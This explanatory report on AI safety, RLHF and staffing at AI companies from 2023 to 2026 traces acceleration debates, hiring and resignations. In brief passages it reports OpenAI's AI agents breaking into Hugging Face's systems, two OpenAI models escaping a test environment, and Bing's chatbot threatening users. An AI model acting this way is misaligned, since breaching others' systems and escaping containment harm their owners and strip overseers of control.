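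Andy Matuschak, who writes about research and technology, found the 2023 argument unpersuasive because it ignored incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all gain by going faster, and the company had not explained how it would resist that incentive or considered how its actions would affect other companies. Anthropic promised that if safety turned out to be unachievable, it would "sound the alarm" and help the world prevent dangerous AI, but it did not specify what evidence would persuade it that safety was unachievable.

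### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The dispute over acceleration centres on a method that safety researchers helped to develop and that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. A language model fresh from training simply continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns it into something that answers:

1. The model produces several responses to the same request.
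2. People say which ones they prefer.
3. A second model learns to predict those preferences.
4. The first model practises by trial and error, and learns to give answers that the second model rates highly.

The second model stands in for the human judges, so the judges need to look at only a small sample. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

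Christiano wanted a way to train AI on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. He expected the method to fail once AI did things that people could not evaluate, but thought researchers had to build the simple version before they could fix it. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply it to language models. Ziegler, the recruit whom 80,000 Hours had held up as an example, was the first author of the team's 2019 paper. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

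Christiano is a clearer example of a recruitment effect than Amodei. He took up the work because he was worried about AI, and his research made AI more useful. Whether he was a builder depends on how much the method he worked on advanced the technology, which he and his critics dispute.

### Christiano's estimate and his critics

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023, arguing that it was not yet very important commercially because training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that others would have adopted the method anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back, he said, might have made later progress more abrupt, because companies would have underestimated their models until they discovered what the models could do.

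In a note he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Christiano added the note partly because of comments by Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers write. Habryka had disputed the claim that RLHF was not very important commercially. He thought it was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved the underlying model in other ways, and that ChatGPT succeeded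 because it was easy to use and people had not realised how good language models already were.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that this was plausible and estimated that the extra money would bring AGI forward by a week or two. Habryka replied that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending, and that the race might have larger effects.

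| Who made the estimate | What might have sped up AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI a few days sooner |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI one to four weeks sooner |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | AGI 8 to 16 weeks sooner |
| Remmelt Ellen | The existence of OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT at least a few years sooner |

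Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make the method's share at least four to eight weeks. Ellen, who has supported a training programme for safety researchers, has a broader complaint, because he blames Amodei's group for enlarging the models as well as for making them easier to use. All these figures are guesses, as Christiano and Habryka said of their own. Both also had a stake in the answer, because Christiano was judging his own career and Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI.

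Microsoft provided a rough test in February 2023, when it released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The chatbot could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

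### Would others have found the method?

Researchers had trained simple programs on human feedback before 2017, so the basic idea did not depend on people who feared AI. There is more evidence that applying it to large language models did. Habryka pointed out that before ChatGPT, no company focused on capabilities had built its own system for this, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with RLHF in September 2022, but Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, helped lead that work.

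After ChatGPT, other companies caught up quickly. Meta used RLHF in the Llama 2 models it released in July 2023, less than eight months later. OpenAI's published papers made that easier, but Meta's speed suggests that a large company could master the method within a year once it had a commercial reason to. Christiano's view that others would have adopted RLHF anyway is therefore plausible, though safety researchers probably made it available sooner. Without their work, it seems more likely that chatbots would have been delayed by some months than by several years.

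The stronger charge is that safety researchers helped to build the language models themselves. Christiano conceded that their part in training these models was the best argument against their influence. Hao reports that Google's leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model after GPT-3, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT. When Irving joined DeepMind in 2019, he circulated a memo from OpenAI arguing for larger language models. Without people like Amodei and Irving, companies might have taken perhaps a year or two longer to commit to much larger models. But Google had invented the type of neural network that GPT used, and OpenAI had Sutskever and Radford, so someone would very likely have tried anyway.

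### An example to rivals, or another competitor?

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It used Claude for safety research and did not release it to the public until 2023, when rivals had narrowed the gap. Semafor reports that Tallinn thinks the company could have released it much earlier. The delay was real restraint, because an early release might have brought Anthropic the fame and customers that went to OpenAI. But it did not prevent the race, which began when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

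Anthropic soon caught up with its rivals. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company was telling investors it needed $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Moskovitz and the writer Gwern Branwen had both believed, after conversations with Amodei, that Anthropic would not release models that pushed the frontier. Some employees later said this had never been an explicit commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said did push the frontier.

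The best evidence that Anthropic changed its rivals' conduct is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a promise not to train or release models above certain levels of danger without matching safeguards. 80,000 Hours says the policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind, which published similar ones within the following year. The British government was also asking companies for such policies that autumn, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them. Some legislatures have since made publication compulsory. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Critics say Anthropic lobbied to weaken that law and an earlier Californian bill.

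However, a published policy is easy to copy, and it restrains a company only if the company would follow it even when that meant falling behind. Habryka objected that the name "responsible scaling" implies that companies should keep scaling. Christiano, who had by then joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic, welcomed the policies as a way to reduce risk but thought the public should demand more than companies would volunteer.

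Anthropic took experienced people from OpenAI in 2021, which may have slowed OpenAI for a while, but it then hired many more and raised billions of dollars from Google and Amazon. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety plans, warns that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and lists running out of computing power among the dangers. If that is right, a company founded to study the most powerful models safely has to keep building more powerful ones for as long as its competitors do.

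## Public alarm, hiring and resignations at AI companies, 2023–2026

Warnings about superintelligence circulated mostly among AI researchers, technology investors and readers of a few books and blogs until 2022, when ChatGPT gave the wider public a reason to listen. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked companies to stop training their most advanced systems for six months. More than 1,000 experts signed it, Fortune (2023) reported. One was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the Turing Award, a top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In May Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI,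 DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

A graduate looking for work that summer could therefore hear a potential employer warn that its product might kill everyone. If public warnings can keep people out of a field, they had a good chance of doing so here.

No AI company paused after the 2023 warnings, and Elon Musk, who had signed the March letter calling for a pause, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. The field lost little of Geoffrey Hinton's research when he left Google, because he was 75 and near the end of his career.

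### Hiring after the warnings

Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, gives staff numbers for three companies that trained large language models in 2023:

| Company | Staff early in 2023 | Staff later in 2023 | Increase | Money raised by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 105% | $11 billion |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 253% | over $7 billion |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | 83% | $435 million |

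The growth of Anthropic, whose leaders talked a great deal about danger, is weak evidence that the warnings recruited people. It grew fastest in percentage terms, but it started with only 85 employees and added fewer people than OpenAI did. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and did not present itself as a safety company, nearly doubled its staff with about a sixteenth of Anthropic's money. ChatGPT had brought customers and investors to all three, so they would have been hiring even without the warnings about extinction.

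The wider job market also pushed people towards AI. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, found that the share of engineers who specialise in AI and machine learning had grown by 39% since ChatGPT's launch, while the share who build the visible parts of websites and apps had fallen by about 25%. Twelve large technology companies were hiring roughly 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. A young programmer who avoided AI because of the extinction statement would have passed up work in one of the few parts of the industry that was still growing.

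Staff numbers don't measure how many people turned the work down. A company with many applicants for each job can fill every post even if half of the best candidates refuse to apply, just as the missile-defence office could do without the physicists who signed the pledge. Measuring deterrence would require asking people who are still choosing a career, as Julie Pfeiffer did with young virologists in 2015.

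Surveys of AI researchers suggest that a person can believe the warnings and stay in the field. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In the first survey in this series, in 2016, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The wording of the questions differed, but researchers seem to have become more worried while the field was growing. However, the surveys miss people who left the field out of fear, because they would no longer be presenting papers.

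### Who resigned

The table lists nine people who left after a dispute about AI's dangers or gave those dangers as a reason. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of their resignations.

| Person | Left | Job | Reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Neural network research | To speak freely about the risks | Public warnings |
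| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Preparing for AGI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | A nonprofit that warns about AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist | A project that mattered to him personally | Safe Superintelligence, a new AI company |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Adviser on readiness for AGI | Had done much of what he set out to do | Independent policy work |
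| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety research | "The world is in peril" | Said he might study poetry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Safety research | Companies need outside checks | METR, which evaluates AI systems |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 8 September 2026 | Training new models | Companies are racing to superintelligence | Public call for a coordinated slowdown |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Writing safety reports | "Culture is broken" | Essay in *The Atlantic* |

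Only three of the nine, Hinton, Sutskever and Coxon, worked mainly on making AI more capable, and Sutskever continued that work at his own company. The other six studied the risks or guarded against them, so when they left, the companies lost people who might have made the technology safer.

Coxon is the best example of a builder who was deterred. He was 27 and researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. According to Alexander, he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. In his resignation posts, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind.

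But he had been doing this work for three years, so he must have started around September 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. The public warnings didn't keep him out. He put more weight on what he had seen and heard inside the companies, where executives who sounded moderate in the press privately told colleagues they were afraid. He also mentioned an attack that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

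Robinson's dates are similar. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he joined at about the time of the pause letter. In his essay, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system and then fixing whatever went wrong. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

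Other departures had less to do with the warnings. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the week of Sharma's resignation, for varying reasons. In 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. A list of people who left AI companies would not separate these departures from those more closely tied to the warnings.

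### Resignations compared with total staff

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to count 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies in August 2026. Alexander thinks there have been dozens of resignations besides the famous ones. Even 100 resignations would be less than 0.5% of Zeki's total, and the companies have hired far more than 100 people since 2023.

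Resignations mattered much more for the small groups that worked on safety. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 were left by that August. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. The 30 were about 4% of OpenAI's 770 employees in late 2023. The loss would have cut their share to about 2% even if the company had hired nobody in 2024, and it was hiring quickly. Kokotajlo was a critic who had just left, and some of the 14 who left may have had other reasons, but the departures were public enough that colleagues could have contradicted his figure if it was badly wrong.

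OpenAI grew while the group most worried about its products shrank by nearly half, a change that staff totals would hide. OpenAI also broke up the team that Sutskever and Leike had led, which had never received all the computing power the company had promised it. Leike's complaint, reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), suggests that the company's priorities helped drive out people like him, who had joined because they believed the warnings and left because they thought OpenAI no longer did.

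Counting public resignations also misses people who leave out of worry but stay quiet, which can let them keep friends and sometimes money. Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Many people in his position would have made that promise.

### Moving between AI companies

Some of those who left OpenAI with worries about AI joined or founded rival companies. Leike went to Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's first recruits, followed him there in August 2024 and then moved to Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started in June 2024, describes its only product as a safe superintelligence. An adviser who had urged him to quit OpenAI because of the danger would have seen him start another company trying to build the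 technology they feared.

As far as anyone has reported, most moves had nothing to do with safety. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined competing AI developers. Others started companies, including David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go and raised $1.1 billion for his startup. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving for higher pay and shares in companies about to go public, and because of low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked being moved from open-ended science to improving Google's products.

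Figures on how well companies attract and keep staff come from Zeki and SignalFire, two firms that collect public career information. Neither is one of the AI companies, so their figures are more independent than employers' own claims. Zeki's figures cover research and engineering jobs. SignalFire's retention figures (2025) give the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains.

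| Company | Growth in research staff per year since 2022 | People hired for each one who left | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | – | 3 (2025) | 64% |

Anthropic does best in every column, but its 80% retention rate is only slightly above DeepMind's 78%. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its rate covers roughly a hundred people and the lead amounts to about two of them. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures has since fallen from 12 to 2, so its retention figure is probably out of date. SignalFire also found, according to Fortune (2025), that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. SignalFire's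 researchers thought this was partly natural, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had many long-serving staff who were ready to move.

Anthropic had about 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a website's summary that gives no source for the number. In November the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that half of its employees had been there for less than about nine months, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* cited this in raising questions about the company's culture. Growth is enough to explain the short tenures, because a workforce that grows by 152% a year doubles in nine months, so half of its members would be that new even if nobody left.

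If Kedrosky is right, half of Anthropic's staff arrived in 2026, when the warnings were well known to people working in AI. Some may have come because of the warnings. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) describes a surge of interest in Anthropic among job candidates and suggests that its apparently principled stance has given it a "halo effect". It also mentions the company's momentum and its hiring of Andrej Karpathy, a famous researcher, in May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept most of his staff despite refusing to match the very high salaries that Meta was offering. Like OpenAI's low first salaries, this suggests that employees thought the work was right. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave employees with shares a strong financial reason to stay.

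The two companies differ more clearly in what their employees believe. Coxon, who worked at both, wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was explaining why both groups were wrong to continue, so he had no reason to flatter either. His description fits the moves of people like Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic. Since 2021 worried researchers have tended to gather at Anthropic, which could happen without the industry as a whole becoming more or less worried.

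### Should worried people leave?

On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He admitted that, until ChatGPT changed his mind, he had ignored warnings for years because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and had believed whatever allowed him to continue. He said he was not judging people who stayed at the companies, but asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

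Bengio mainly argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to release. RLHF, a safety method that also helped make chatbots popular, is some evidence for this. He also rejects the argument that a company must race to beat a rival, whether China or another American company. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build AI safely, so it makes little difference which gets there first. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and decided to keep their heads down.

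Bengio acknowledged "real reasons to continue", especially that insiders have more information and resources than the public. He also asked readers to give their time and talent to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and announced that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Anthropic's founders made a similar appeal in 2021, when they invited worried people to leave a reckless company for a careful one that would build AI, though Bengio may well be right that his organisation is different, since it has no shareholders.

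In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that safety researchers he knows believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The first concern is an argument for staying, and Bengio's appeal strengthens it more than an ordinary call to quit would, because he addressed only people who care most about safety. If all of them quit and nobody else did, the companies would keep most of their staff but lose almost everyone inclined to object.

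The effect of a resignation depends on the leaver's job. If a pretraining researcher like Coxon quits, the company either slows down or hires a replacement, and the world is no worse off. 80,000 Hours argued that the companies are short of talent, in which case they do slow down a little. If a safety researcher quits and the company does not replace them, it loses some of its ability to notice danger. So Bengio's advice seems strongest for builders, though he wasn't mainly addressing them. It seems weakest for safety staff whose employers listen to them, and stronger for those who have been overruled, as Leike thought he had been.

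Employees can also act together without resigning. On 28 July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to 1,171. The signatories said that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anybody's ability to control it, and that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

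The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, explained in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so only coordination would work. On this view, resigning is a way of stopping unilaterally. A thousand employees who know the technology can make a government listen, but they would lose some of that influence if they left.

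However, these employees gave up nothing by signing. They asked somebody else to act, and Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the request, whereas the physicists who signed the missile-defence pledge in 1985 promised to refuse money. Even if all the signers had been among the 20,900 people Zeki counted, they would have made up less than 6% of that group. The signatures show that worried people remain at every large company, including in senior posts, but not that they would disobey an instruction to go faster.

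The reaction to Coxon's resignation six weeks later was similar. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but stayed at the company. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan for continuing to build AI (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Anyone who accepts Anthropic's case for building AI at the frontier may conclude that a more frightening forecast makes it more important to be there.

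Benton went to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the dangers of AI systems, because he doubted that governments would restrain companies whose work they could not see. Someone who makes this move gives up influence inside one company but can still use what they learned there.

### Is talk of extinction advertising?

Sceptics may doubt that these were real warnings. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports their view that companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Alexander describes three versions of the charge. The first is that a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running an office. The second is that newspapers that write about extinction have less space for plagiarism and water use. The third is that, if AI is dangerous, the government may let only a few large companies make it.

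The fear is much older than the companies, so nobody can have invented it to sell their products. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, by Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, traces the idea year by year. When Grace stayed with people worried about AI in California in 2009, there were about twenty of them in the area, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI existed. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. Altman wrote about the threat some months before he proposed OpenAI.

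That does not settle whether companies use it to sell products now, as a reader of Grace's article objected. The reader added that a founder who talks about superintelligence can hardly avoid talking about risk, and that a little danger makes an investment sound important without sounding like boasting. The reader also suggested that chief executives might want to attract talented people who care about safety. This last suggestion matters most for recruitment, and it is plausible because OpenAI's founders wrote their launch announcement mainly to attract researchers. A warning could help a company recruit even if it were sincere.

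There is better evidence against the idea that alarm sells products. Many people with AI to sell have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears hysterical, and LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Anthropic became quieter when it had the most to gain from impressing investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly in the document it had to publish before selling shares, and tried to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI and would probably have found most treatments too mild. But a company that thought talk of extinction would raise its share price would have said more about it.

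The people who resigned are also hard to fit into the theory. Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon warned the public after leaving, when they no longer had a product to promote, and at least two of them risked a great deal of money. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives usually toned it down. His posts reached 169 million views, by paddo's count, about 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, because Americans had turned against the data centres AI companies were building near their homes. People who already resent an industry may be more willing to refuse its jobs, whatever they think about superintelligence.
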